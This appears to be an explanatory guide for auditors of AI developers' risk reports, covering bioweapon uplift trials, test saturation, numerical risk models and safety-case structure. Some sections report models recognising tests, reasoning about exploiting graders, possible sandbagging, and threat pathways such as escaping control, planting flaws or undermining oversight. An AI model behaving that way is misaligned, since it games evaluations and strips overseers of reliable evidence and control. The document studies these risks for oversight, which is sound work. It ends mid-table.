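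The old uplift result of 2.53 is less useful for estimating the danger if the safeguards fail, because that danger depends on how much the current model helps. The result is probably too low for Opus 4.6, which scored 0.91 on one long virology task where Opus 4 scored 0.72. Opus 4.6 was also above the human level at reading scientific figures, while Opus 4 was substantially below it. An auditor should record 2.53 as a result for a model from nine months earlier and mark the uplift from Opus 4.6 as unknown.

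To decide which models need the safeguards Opus 4 has, Anthropic compares scores on automated tests. That works if these tests rank models in the same order as the human trial would. Anthropic published enough scores in 2025 for a rough check:

| Test | Sonnet 3.7 | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift in the planning trial | 1.53 | 1.70 | 2.53 |
| Weapons questions answered better than experts, out of 33 | 18 | 17 | 17 |
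| Average score on creative biology questions | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.45 |

The weapons questions did not indicate that Opus 4 would help people far more than the other two models. Anthropic considers that test unreliable because people grade the answers, though people graded the planning trial as well. The creative questions ranked Opus 4 first but reversed the order of the other two, by margins small enough to be chance. The long virology tasks matched the trial better, with Opus 4 ahead of Sonnet 4 on both. Three models are far too few to settle which automated tests are good substitutes for trials with people, but a company could add a row of results each time it runs such a trial.

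### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

People who can write a better plan may still be unable to carry it out. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested laboratory work itself in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area with little or no laboratory experience and randomly gave 77 of them access to the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, on harmless tasks that stand in for the steps of making a virus. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used a model.

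The main outcome was finishing a core sequence of three tasks. Four people with models (5.2 per cent) and five without (6.6 per cent) did so, a difference that was not statistically significant. People with models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded with a model and 55.3 per cent without, just short of statistical significance. People with models also got further through the steps of most tasks, even when they did not finish.

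The finding of "no significant difference" would be easy to misuse in a risk report. With only nine successes in all, the 95 per cent range for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with a model that cuts people's chances by three-quarters or one that more than doubles them. The trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a model that doubled the odds of finishing. Hong and colleagues later pooled all five tasks and estimated an uplift of 1.42 for a typical task, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86 per cent chance that the models helped at all. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the result they had planned to report.

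The trial was small for its purpose because nearly everyone had expected more successes. Subject experts and superforecasters predicted that 12 per cent of participants would finish without a model and 27 per cent with one. Hong and colleagues had planned for 19 and 40 per cent. These forecasts were too high for both groups, and they implied that a model would more than double the success rate, an effect that did not appear in the results. One trial cannot show that the forecasters are badly calibrated, but a company that relies on expert opinion about uplift should know about this one.

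The two trials do not contradict each other. Both included Opus 4, and Anthropic's figure of 2.53 is within the range for the pooled estimate, though only just. But they measured different things, and each supports a different prediction:

- **The planning trial** can predict how much a model improves a written plan over two days. It can't predict whether anyone could carry the plan out. Every participant's plan contained critical failures, so a score of 63 per cent did not mean that more than half the plans would work. A real attacker, on the other hand, would have months to find the mistakes.
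- **The laboratory trial** can predict how much mid-2025 models help beginners who work alone in a well-equipped laboratory. The organisers supplied the equipment and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain. But participants had at most 156 hours, could not ask another person for help and could not study at home.

Neither trial covers skilled users, organised groups or newer models. Anthropic alone has since released Opus 4.5, 4.6, 4.7, 4.8 and 5. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, helped fund their trial and had a representative on its advisory board, but had no authority over the design. An auditor should note the connection, although the team registered its main outcome in advance, which limits how far anyone could have steered the result.

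### Saturation

A test is saturated when models do so well on it that it can no longer separate a dangerous model from a safe one. On a virology quiz that includes images, Anthropic had used the average expert score of 22.1 per cent as the threshold, but Sonnet 3.7 and every later model in the comparison scored above it. Anthropic declared the test saturated and still released Sonnet 4 with lighter safeguards. By February 2026 the best Claude score was 48.3 per cent, which Anthropic reported only to show the trend.

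That may have been the right decision, since beating experts at a quiz does not make a model a good laboratory assistant. It also means the original cut-off was wrong, and an auditor should ask how Anthropic has changed the way it sets cut-offs since. A low score on such a quiz would still be reassuring, but most current models score high, which leaves open whether they would be good laboratory assistants. Anthropic's research-automation tests have the same problem, as *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* points out.

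When its tests saturate, a company can compare models instead. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concludes that catastrophic risk remains low partly because the model is no more capable than Claude Mythos Preview. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published two months later, makes a similar comparison with Claude Fable 5. This approach saves work, but any mistake in the assessment of the stronger model carries over to the assessment of the weaker one.

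The new model also has to be weaker in every way that matters. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, points out that Opus 4.8 beat Mythos Preview on two of the chemical and biological tests. Anthropic discounted both results. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, Zvi Mowshowitz worried that a company could hold back a model as too dangerous, then justify releasing a weaker one by comparing the two. Mowshowitz did not think this had happened here, but disliked that Anthropic used the comparison to skip much of the manual testing.

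### Weak elicitation

Elicitation means getting the best performance out of a model, and the method can change the score a great deal. Opus 4 averaged 0.45 on the creative biology questions, but scored 0.81 when Anthropic took the best of 30 answers to each question. Anthropic prefers the average because an attacker would not know which of the 30 answers was right. This is reasonable for an attacker who works only on paper, but one who could test several answers would get closer to 0.81. An auditor should ask the company for both scores and for its view of which attackers each one fits.

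Human trials have an elicitation problem too. In the laboratory trial, 40 per cent of the people given models never uploaded a picture to them, and some barely used the models at all. Hong and colleagues suspect that four hours of training was not enough to teach people to use them well. More practised users might have done better, but participants who used the models more were not clearly more successful at growing cells. People in both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any single model, which suggests that some skills are easier to learn by watching than by reading.

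Scores can also be too high. In a set of computer-based biology tasks, Anthropic found that models could sometimes look up or remember a published answer instead of working it out. A remembered answer is very weak evidence that a model has reached a threshold about new weapons. Anthropic excluded such results from its reasoning and said it would fix the test.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell a test from real use might behave differently in each. When the UK's AI Security Institute asked Opus 4.8 to distinguish test material from real use, the model was right 79 per cent of the time, compared with 68 per cent for Opus 4.7. In one set of sabotage tests, Opus 4.8 said unprompted in 26 per cent of cases that it might be in a test. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* takes these figures from Anthropic's card and argues that Anthropic gives them too little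 weight.

Counting a model's written remarks about its grader probably understates the problem. During training, Opus 4.8 wrote about how to satisfy a grader, in ways that departed from the task's purpose, in about 0.1 per cent of episodes. When Anthropic examined the model's internal activity in a sample of episodes, it found signs of reasoning about graders in about 5 per cent of them and signs of reasoning about exploiting graders in about 0.5 per cent. The method is still experimental, and Anthropic considers some of these cases harmless.

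Anthropic also suppressed the internal activity associated with being tested. Opus 4.8 then became moderately more likely to cooperate with misuse and to deceive people, which suggests that some of its good behaviour depends on treating the situation as a test. But disturbing the model in any way might account for part of the effect. As a control, Anthropic suppressed patterns that should have been unrelated to tests, and suppressing one of them reduced the model's remarks about testing by nearly as much.

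A model may also sandbag a capability test, deliberately doing badly so that it appears less able than it is. Anthropic detected no sandbagging when it monitored early internal use of Opus 4.8, but Mowshowitz notes that successful sandbagging would look the same. A capability score from a model that recognises tests is therefore a minimum estimate of its ability. The auditor should check whether the score fits the model's results on similar tasks where it has no reason to hold back, such as ordinary coding or research work. If a model does expert work for customers but fails a much easier weapons-related task, the discrepancy needs an explanation.

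### Rewording a threshold

Even a perfect test result can become hard to interpret if the company rewrites the threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records that, since 2024, the company has not tied its thresholds to tests named in advance. Anthropic argued that fixed tests can miss new risks or be too strict, and that its best tests change too often for the board to approve each one. Those are good reasons to update tests, but when the tests can change, the wording of the threshold is the only fixed point, and Anthropic changed the wording of two thresholds between April and July 2026.

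The first change was to the threshold for automated research, which Version 3.0 had set at two years' progress in one year. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling the progress of AI or doubling the productivity of researchers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), which took effect on 2 April, uses the first meaning. This makes the threshold harder to meet, because twice as much research does not necessarily bring twice as much progress. Anthropic wrote on its website that the update did not significantly change the policy's substance, but the policy's changelog mentions "some substantive changes" to this threshold.

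Three months later, version 3.4 raised the threshold again. Version 3.1 required progress to be double the rate Anthropic would expect without AI's help. Progress must now also be double the fastest sustained rate Anthropic saw before AI began to contribute significantly. Suppose progress once peaked at a sustained 8 units a year, would have slowed to 4 without AI, and stays at 8 with it. That counts as a doubling under version 3.1 but not under version 3.4. Anthropic explained that the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, and that steady progress gives little reason to expect it. The argument is sensible, but the change was substantive. Mowshowitz found the new wording harder to follow but acceptable.

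The second change, in version 3.3, was more disputed. The old threshold for new chemical and biological weapons covered a model that could significantly help a team with moderate resources. The new one covers a model that can replace scarce human experts, so that a well-funded team would no longer need to recruit one of a few hundred leading specialists. The change took effect on 26 May, two days before Anthropic published its card for Opus 4.8. In the card, Anthropic called the change a "clarification" and said its earlier arguments that models had not crossed the old threshold would also apply to the new one.

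Mowshowitz called the new threshold "strictly harder" to reach and accused Anthropic of moving the goalposts. In his view, a lack of top experts is only one of many barriers, and a well-funded state might succeed with second-rate experts. A model that removed several of the other barriers would have met the old threshold but might not meet the new one.

He is right that the new wording recognises fewer kinds of help, but "strictly harder" overstates the change. The old threshold required weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19, while the new one requires only comparable damage. A model that replaced the experts needed for a weapon only as damaging as COVID-19 would cross the new threshold but not the old one.

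The LessWrong commentary makes the more useful objection. Anthropic argued that models it had already assessed as below the old threshold were also below the new one. Readers need the reverse for Opus 4.8, but a model below the new threshold might still be above the old one. As Mowshowitz understands it, Opus 4.8 had crossed neither threshold, but he wanted Anthropic to say so if a model ever crossed only the old one.

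An auditor can assess rewording without settling the dispute over motives. For each change, the auditor records the date, the old and new text and the stated reason, then asks the company to rate its next model against both versions. If the ratings agree, the rewording made no difference to that release. If they differ, the company has to defend the rewording and can't rely on the new test result alone.

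### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

GPT-6 Astra scored 0.528 on OpenAI's virus-shell task, below the cut-off of 0.600. The score is a correlation across 1,100 variants, so its 95 per cent range is about 0.48 to 0.57 by a standard approximation. The cut-off is outside that range, so chance is unlikely to explain Astra's result, whereas it could explain Opus 4's. The range should be wider if many of the variants closely resemble each other, and it does not account for how much a better prompt or better software might raise the score.

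The cut-off is still the weak point. A precise measurement does not help much if nobody knows what a score of 0.600 predicts about designing a pathogen. Anthropic gave Opus 4.8 a similar test, so the two companies could at least compare their models on a shared version and agree on a cut-off before the next release.

Google DeepMind's first weapons threshold concerns expected harm, which is closer to the outcome that matters than a test score is. But no test measures expected harm, so an auditor should ask how the company estimates it from test scores.

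Human trials could help all three companies, but Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) listed only one across seven developers, Anthropic's planning trial. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues included models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but participants could switch between companies' models, so the result does not apply to any one company's models. A company that cites this trial instead of running its own would need to explain why a result from the summer of 2025 still holds for the model it is about to release.

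## Checking base rates and numerical risk models

A company can't calculate the probability of harm from a test result alone, even a sound one. It also needs base rates, such as how many people try to build a weapon each year, which it can't get from testing its model. Suppose a trial finds that a model doubles a beginner's chance of building a weapon. That doubling matters far more if hundreds of beginners try every year than if one tries every century.

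### The chain from attempts to harm

The calculation has four inputs:

1. The number of serious attempts in a year.
2. The chance that an attempt succeeds without AI.
3. The factor by which AI multiplies that chance.
4. The harm from each success.

Extra harm per year = attempts × chance without AI × (AI multiplier − 1) × harm per success

The formula subtracts 1 from the multiplier because some attacks would have succeeded anyway. If AI also attracts more attackers, the company has to work out the total harm with and without AI and take the difference.

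This example uses invented inputs for a cyberattack that cuts power to a large city. With the middle values, AI adds 10 × 0.005 × (2 − 1) × $5 billion = $250 million of expected harm a year. The last two columns show how that figure changes when one input moves to its low or high value and the others stay at their middle values.

| Input | Low | Middle | High | Extra harm at low value | Extra harm at high value |
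|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 2 | 10 | 50 | $50 million | $1.25 billion |
| Chance of success without AI | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% | $50 million | $1 billion |
| AI multiplier | 1.2 | 2 | 4 | $50 million | $750 million |
| Harm per success | $2 billion | $5 billion | $10 billion | $100 million | $500 million |

The number of attempts has the largest effect here, because its high value is 25 times its low one. Capability tests help estimate only the multiplier. If each pair of low and high values marks a 90 per cent range and the inputs are independent, the 90 per cent range for the extra harm is roughly $10 million to $2.3 billion, so the top is about 220 times the bottom. If a perfect trial fixed the multiplier at 2, the top would still be about 110 times the bottom. The company would therefore learn more from a good study of attackers than from another test of its model.

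### What company documents supply

Anthropic's February 2026 report discusses most of these inputs for known biological weapons, but gives few numbers for them.

| Input | What Anthropic gives |
|---|---|
| Attempts | Chemical and biological attacks have been rare |
| Chance of success without AI | No figure; past attacks caused limited casualties |
| Change due to AI | 2.53 times, for written plans and an older model |
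| Harm per success | Trillions of dollars, from studies of COVID-19 |

A reader cannot multiply these together. Anthropic writes that "AI capabilities could materially increase the likelihood of such events" and, in a footnote to that sentence, cites Righetti's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025), a GovAI report that gives a number for every input. But Anthropic repeats none of the report's numbers and rates the risk in words.

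Anthropic comes closer to a calculation in its discussion of sabotage by AI models. It is most concerned about sabotage that would raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by half or more, and reasons that the expected harm from a 50 per cent rise would be about half that of the catastrophe. The arithmetic is correct, but Anthropic gives neither a starting likelihood nor a probability that the sabotage happens.

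OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish even less of the chain, since neither company's framework gives a numerical probability of harm. Companies that sign the code of practice under the EU's AI Act are now expected to do more, by estimating and modeling the largest risks with "state of the art" methods. The code does not define these methods, and *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) found no consensus on what they are.

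### GovAI's estimate for bioterrorism

Righetti estimated the yearly chance that a lone attacker, or a group of up to five people, causes an epidemic that kills more than 10,000. The inputs come from population statistics, past terrorist plots, interviews and a survey. Righetti divided potential attackers into three categories. The bottom row of the table below is the product of the other rows.

| | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Other people |
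|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money to try | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Share who could make a virus in a laboratory | 20% | 1% | 0.05% |
| Share of those who could overcome practical obstacles | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| Number who would try in a year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Expected attacks per year | 0.0059 | 0.0016 | 0.0003 |

The total is about 0.0077 attacks a year, or one every 130 years. Righetti gave each attack a 20 per cent chance of starting an epidemic, which makes the yearly risk about 0.15 per cent. The 90 per cent range is 0.02 to 1.4 per cent. People with PhDs account for three-quarters of the risk, although they are less than 0.1 per cent of the people counted.

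Righetti then asked what would happen if an AI system passed two tests. In the first, a trial would have to show that AI enables an extra 10 per cent of science graduates to make an influenza virus within three months. In the second, graduates with AI would have to write attack plans that expert judges consider satisfactory. Righetti put the yearly risk in that case at 1.05 per cent, before any new safeguards. Multiplying the inputs by hand gives a similar figure and shows where the increase comes from:

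| Change, added to those above it | Yearly chance of an epidemic |
|---|---|
| No help from AI | 0.15% |
| Graduates' laboratory success rises from 1% to 11% | 0.47% |
| PhDs' success doubles and other people's rises to 1% | 0.68% |
| Graduates and other people become twice as likely to try | 1.13% |

The laboratory trial would measure only the first of these changes, which accounts for about a third of the increase. Nearly half of the increase comes from the assumption that people are more likely to attempt an attack if they expect to succeed, which is plausible but can't be checked with a capability test.

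In the trial with 153 novices, people with mid-2025 models finished the core tasks 1.4 percentage points less often than people without them, with a 95 per cent range of roughly −9 to +6 points. An improvement of 10 points therefore looks unlikely for those models, although the trial did not test the whole process of making an influenza virus.

Righetti estimates that expected deaths rise from 2,000 a year to 14,000, and values the increase at about $100 billion. But these death figures are medians, the middle results of many simulations, and an expected value is an average. A company weighing costs against benefits should use the average, which is much higher because a few simulated epidemics are enormous. If the results follow a log-normal curve, a common shape for quantities like this, the averages are about four times the medians and the increase is nearer 50,000 deaths a year than 12,000.

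Righetti also concludes that the increase would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm, for which thousands of deaths are enough. But that definition describes how bad an outcome is, while 12,000 deaths a year is an outcome multiplied by its probability. AI changes how often epidemics happen in Righetti's model, but most of them would count as severe harm with or without it.

### Choosing a reference class for attackers

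The hardest input to estimate is the share of capable people who would attempt an attack. Righetti looked at several sources for this rate, and their estimates vary enormously. The table applies each rate to the roughly 97,500 people who, based on the figures above, could carry out an attack today.

| Source of the rate | Attempts a year per million people | Resulting frequency of epidemics |
|---|---|---|
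| People who act violently on certain extreme beliefs (lowest estimate) | 0.00002 | One in 2.6 million years |
| Past attackers who might have chosen an epidemic if they could | 0.01 | One in 5,000 years |
| Plots to kill a US president | 0.1 | One in 500 years |
| Highest answers in a survey of experts and forecasters | 100 | Two a year |

The historical record rules out the last row, since nobody has ever deliberately caused such an epidemic. Righetti gave the survey little weight, suspecting that some respondents had misread the question. The two middle rows are both defensible but differ by a factor of ten.

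For PhDs, Righetti chose 0.3 per million, above both of the middle rows. Trained biologists are more likely to think of such an attack and to expect it to work, and the chief suspect in the 2001 anthrax letters was an anthrax researcher. These are sensible reasons for a higher rate, but they do not show that PhDs are ten times as likely to try as other graduates. If the two groups had the same rate, the risk without AI would fall by a factor of three, from 0.15 to about 0.05 per cent.

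The group used to calculate a rate matters as much as the choice of events. Righetti counts about 32 plots against US presidents per 400 million person-years (a person-year is one person living for one year). But Americans have lived through roughly 19 billion person-years since 1945. Unless the 400 million refers to a narrower group, the rate should be about 50 times lower. An auditor should ask who is in the denominator and whether they match the people in the risk model.

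Public records can also miss attempts. They contain about eight US incidents involving the poison ricin this century, or one every three years. Some experts told Righetti that more than ten people a year intend to use it, roughly 30 times the recorded rate. Police do not have to report every plot they stop, so a government may be able to give a company a better base rate than any public database.

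A company should calculate its result with at least two reasonable reference classes and publish all the results. If some support release and others do not, the decision depends on the choice of class, and the company has to defend that choice.

### Asking panels for the final probability

Another approach is to ask people directly how likely the harm is. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 superforecasters to forecast the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028, and how that chance would change in 13 scenarios for AI. The medians below come from the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

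| Condition | Median expert forecast |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The safeguards would remove nearly 90 per cent of the increase. They include measures against jailbreaks (ways round a model's safety training), a requirement that developers keep the most capable models' weights private, and a law making DNA suppliers screen their customers and orders. No company could introduce all of these alone, so a risk report that cites the 0.4 per cent figure should state which are in place.

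The second and third rows are hard to reconcile. Enabling half of non-experts to make a virus would change the world much more than a high score on a written test, yet the experts gave it a slightly lower risk. They may have reacted to the general idea of AI doing something alarming without thinking through each scenario.

A later survey adds to the doubt. Most of the experts had expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. Their conditional forecasts implied that the 2028 risk would then be about 1.5 per cent. After o3's result, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* and again got a median of 0.3 per cent, for a slightly broader kind of outbreak. The two panels had different members, so this does not prove that anyone was inconsistent. But a company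 that relies on a conditional forecast should survey the same people again when the condition is met.

Parry and colleagues also found wide disagreement around the median. A quarter of respondents put the risk at 0.005 per cent or less and a quarter at 1 per cent or more, a gap of at least 200-fold. The 77 respondents had also predicted the results of the trial with 153 novices. Virologists were the least accurate, with median predictions of 30 per cent success without AI and 40 per cent with it, when both true figures were below 7 per cent. Superforecasters predicted 8 and 16 per cent. The differences between the groups could be due to chance, but they are a reason not to assume that virologists are the best judges of uplift.

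Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again, knowing the trial's results. Their median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent, and their answers converged. They had also seen each other's forecasts, so they may have been following the group. The most useful answers were about future trials. The median respondent would put the outbreak risk at 0.3 per cent if 5 per cent of participants with AI completed the core tasks, and at 1.3 per cent if half did. A tenfold increase in laboratory success would therefore raise the median estimate about fourfold. A company could use this relationship to interpret its next laboratory trial, provided it also reports how widely the answers varied.

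The GovAI and Forecasting Research Institute figures do not independently confirm each other, because Righetti worked on both studies and used answers from the Institute's survey as evidence for the GovAI inputs. Six experts and five superforecasters then reviewed the GovAI estimate. Their median estimate of the risk rose from 0.1 per cent without AI to 0.6 per cent with it. This was fairly close to Righetti's figures, but the reviewers had first read a draft of Righetti's reasoning. Even so, some reviewers' 90 per cent ranges for the same input did not overlap.

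### SaferAI's method for cyberattacks

SaferAI tried its method on cyberattacks first, partly because they are far more common than biological attacks and so have more reliable base rates. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) begin by choosing an attacker, a target and a type of attack, such as a criminal gang holding a hospital's files to ransom. They then split the risk into the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes, the chance of success at each step and the damage. Most of the values for a world without AI come from incident records and case studies.

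The team then links those values to test scores. For each uncertain input, it picks about five tasks of increasing difficulty from a public cybersecurity test. Experts answer questions such as "If this is the hardest task an AI system can reliably solve, how likely is a gang with access to the system to develop the malware?" Their answers form a curve from test score to probability, which the team can use to get an estimate for a new model without consulting the experts again. Finally, a computer draws values from the experts' ranges thousands of times to produce a range for the total damage.

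The experts follow the IDEA protocol, and superforecasters question their reasoning during the discussion. One scenario can take the experts up to a month of part-time work. To check the figures for a world without AI, Murray and colleagues secretly changed three of the 12 probabilities they sent to a reviewer, who objected to all three. Other companies could copy this simple test, although one reviewer and three false numbers are not much evidence.

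The method has gaps that probably make its estimates too low. Experts estimate AI's effects on the number of attackers and on the chance of success, but the method does not measure how the two vary together, even though more people may attack when success is more likely. Murray and colleagues acknowledge this gap and say the method is likely to understate the risk from very rare and very large losses. They chose scenarios that mostly resemble past attacks, so the estimates would omit an entirely new kind of attack.

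The main advantage of a numerical risk model is that its errors can be detected. If a company predicts that AI will increase the damage from some kind of cyberattack tenfold, and yearly losses stay flat, the company knows that something in the model is wrong. A prediction of "significantly higher damage" would be much harder to refute.

### Language models in place of experts

A conventional Delphi study takes three to four months, longer than the gap between many model releases. SaferAI therefore also asked a language model to play five cybersecurity specialists with different backgrounds, and averaged the answers. The averages closely matched the estimates of one of the two groups of human experts. A companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), applies the method to cyberattacks and compares human and simulated panels.

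*Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) tested the idea more thoroughly. In its version of Delphi, copies of a model play experts with different specialities, and another copy acts as the facilitator. Nobody can observe the true chance of most attacks, so the study used a substitute with known answers. The panel saw the scores of all but one AI system on a cybersecurity test and predicted the missing score.

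Across three tests, the scores predicted by GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.98 with the true scores. Their average error was about 5 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points for predicting the average of the other scores. When Lorenz and Fritz removed the names of the AI systems and the tests, the correlation collapsed, so the panels' predictions drew on prior knowledge of the systems and not only on patterns in the numbers.

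Three limitations narrow how these results can be used. The prediction test used a single round, so it shows that the models estimate well but not that the discussion helps. On one of the tests, the panel was furthest off when the hidden system was better than every system it had seen, which is the position of a company assessing its most capable model yet. The panels' ranges were also too narrow. They contained the true score only 39 to 80 per cent of the time, depending on the test, so a risk estimate built from them would look more certain than it is.

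Lorenz and Fritz also repeated three studies that had used human experts, two on cyberattacks and one on rising sea levels. The simulated panels agreed with the human ones on most questions. They differed most on forecasts for the distant future and on open-ended counts. The number of attempts, the input that mattered most in the power-cut example, is an open-ended count, so simulated estimates of it may be less reliable. One persistent gap came from an ambiguous question. When Lorenz and Fritz reworded it and ran the panel again, the estimates became consistent.

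These panels may currently be most useful for finding badly worded questions before a company's human experts spend time on them. Five characters played by one model do not provide five independent opinions, because they share the same training and probably the same blind spots. If a company uses its own model to estimate the danger of that model or its successor, an auditor should ask for a second panel run on a competitor's model.

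### Do the numbers hide guesses?

The objection that numbers make guesswork look precise applies more strongly to a chain of multiplied estimates than to a single figure. The nuclear industry's methods assume that engineers can list most of the ways a plant might fail. Jackson and colleagues argue that this assumption does not hold for general-purpose AI, which people use in endlessly varied settings. The calculation also starts from a baseline. In biology, the Federation of American Scientists (2026) reports, experts warned that uncertain data and the role of hands-on skill make it hard to set a credible one.

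In Righetti's report, the 20 per cent chance that an attack becomes an epidemic comes largely from private conversations with experts, so outsiders cannot check it. Survey answers on a related question, whether a suitable virus is already known, fell into two clusters, so any figure in the middle would represent almost nobody's view. A newspaper could quote the report's "$100 billion a year" without mentioning either limitation.

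But a label depends on the same guesses. To rate the risk from known biological weapons "very low" in February, Anthropic's staff must have had some belief about how many people would try. Readers can't tell whether the staff would have agreed with Righetti's figure of 0.3 per million or thought it absurd.

Published numbers also let readers find mistakes. In one place Righetti describes raising graduates' chance of overcoming practical obstacles to 50 per cent, but the table of inputs has 26 per cent. The summary tables label the same row as the share of attackers who would be caught, when it is the share who would succeed. Readers can calculate the effect of the first mistake, which they couldn't do if the risk were described only in words. It hardly matters, because using 50 per cent for both graduates and other people raises the yearly risk only from 0.15 to 0.19 per cent.

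An auditor can answer much of the objection by asking the company to label each input as data, a panel's estimate or one person's judgement. In Righetti's model, the number of biology PhDs is mostly data, the laboratory success rates rely heavily on a panel, and the rate at which PhDs would attempt an attack is Righetti's own judgement. This rate has the weakest support and accounts for most of the risk without AI, so it is the first input to check.

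## Checking the structure of safety cases

A safety case connects claims rather than multiplying numbers as a risk model does. The developer starts with a claim such as "this model is safe enough for our staff to use", divides it into smaller claims, divides some of those again, and gives evidence for each of the lowest claims. An auditor could accept every piece of evidence and still reject the conclusion, because the smaller claims may leave out a danger or may all depend on the same assumption.

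### Splitting a claim into parts

Forecasting research supports splitting a problem into parts (audit question 2), because forecasters can estimate each part from the evidence that suits it. If one estimate is too high and another too low, the errors partly cancel. In Armstrong's 2001 handbook, Donald MacGregor recommended the method for very uncertain quantities and warned that it can make estimates worse when people already have a fair idea of the answer. The risk of an AI catastrophe is uncertain enough for his recommendation to apply, but the errors may not cancel when every estimate depends on the same belief.

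People can also overlook causes that a fault tree leaves out. In *Fault Trees* (1978), the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might not start and asked how often each would be the cause. People who saw the full diagram attributed about 8 per cent of failures to "all other problems". Another group saw a diagram without three of the main branches, including faulty ignition. This group should have attributed about 47 per cent to "all other problems", which now included the missing causes, but attributed only 14 per cent.

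### The formula in Anthropic's August report

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report contains an unusually detailed argument about misaligned models. It covers Claude Mythos 5 and "Model 2", a slightly more capable internal model that Anthropic does not plan to release, as Axios reported. In its April update on Mythos Preview, Anthropic arranged its evidence mostly by type, such as training records and alignment tests. The August report arranges its evidence by claim, so readers can more easily see what each conclusion depends on.

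Anthropic lists eight pathways to catastrophe. A model could hold back effort on safety research or actively undermine it. It could plant flaws in code or in the training data of later models, escape from the company's control, or keep running inside the company without permission. It could also undermine research at other AI developers or decisions in major governments. Anthropic then divides the total risk in two steps:

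Total risk = natural misalignment through the eight pathways + natural misalignment through other pathways + deliberately engineered misalignment

Natural misalignment through the eight pathways = known + unknown pervasive + unknown context-dependent

Misalignment is "known" if Anthropic has reason to think it exists. Unknown misalignment is "pervasive" if it would affect a wide range of situations, so that training or testing ought to reveal it. It is "context-dependent" if it would appear only under conditions that tests could plausibly miss. For each of the three kinds, Anthropic multiplies three terms:

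Risk = probability that the misalignment exists × expected harm if it does × fraction of the harm that nobody prevents

Anthropic fills in the terms with words:

| Kind of misalignment | Probability | Expected harm | Unmitigated fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, because Anthropic has observed it | Low | Low |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very low | No rating | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Low, for probability and harm together | (see previous column) | Low |

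The formula can't be wrong, because every case of misalignment is either known or unknown, and either pervasive or not. Mowshowitz calls it an accounting identity and doubts that it is useful when nobody knows how to measure the terms. It still helps an auditor see where a rating is missing. Anthropic gives no rating for the harm that severe pervasive misalignment would do, so the argument about that kind of misalignment depends entirely on the other two terms.

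An assessor cannot multiply ratings such as "low" without assigning them numbers. If "low" means 10 per cent, two "low" probabilities multiply to 1 per cent, and if it means 1 per cent, they multiply to 0.01 per cent. Expected harm also needs a unit, such as deaths or dollars, for "low" to mean anything.

Addition is easier to check, because a sum of risks is at least as large as its largest part. Anthropic rates the risk from engineered misalignment "low", so the total cannot be lower, as Mowshowitz points out. Anthropic believed its arguments still supported "very low", which could be right for natural misalignment but not for the total.

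The rating for engineered misalignment is open to dispute. Anthropic argues that it would be hard to plant misalignment without being detected, and that few people would want to cause a catastrophe. Mowshowitz replies that someone could plant a flaw for a smaller purpose and cause much worse harm by accident.

### When the parts share an assumption

Suppose a company has three safeguards, and each fails 10 per cent of the time. If they fail independently, the chance that all three fail together is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 per cent. Now suppose all three depend on one assumption, such as "the model cannot tell when we are watching", and there is a 5 per cent chance that it is wrong. If it is wrong, all three fail. The chance of total failure becomes:

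0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 100% = about 5.1%

That is about 50 times the first answer. Better safeguards would hardly help, because even if each failed only 1 per cent of the time when the assumption held, the total would still be 5.0 per cent. Halving the chance that the assumption is wrong would reduce the total to 2.6 per cent, so the company should focus on doing that. Engineers call it common-cause failure when one problem defeats several safeguards, and they look for it in places like nuclear plants, where one flood can disable several backup generators.

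In Anthropic's argument, the shared assumption is Claim 1, that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities". Anthropic defines these as a model's ability to intentionally undermine the oversight that the company uses to evaluate its behaviour and limit harm. Its evidence is that the models do badly at reasoning without writing their thoughts down, at keeping things out of their written reasoning, and at disguising or carefully choosing their actions. Several other conclusions need this claim:

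| Conclusion | Why it depends on Claim 1 |
|---|---|
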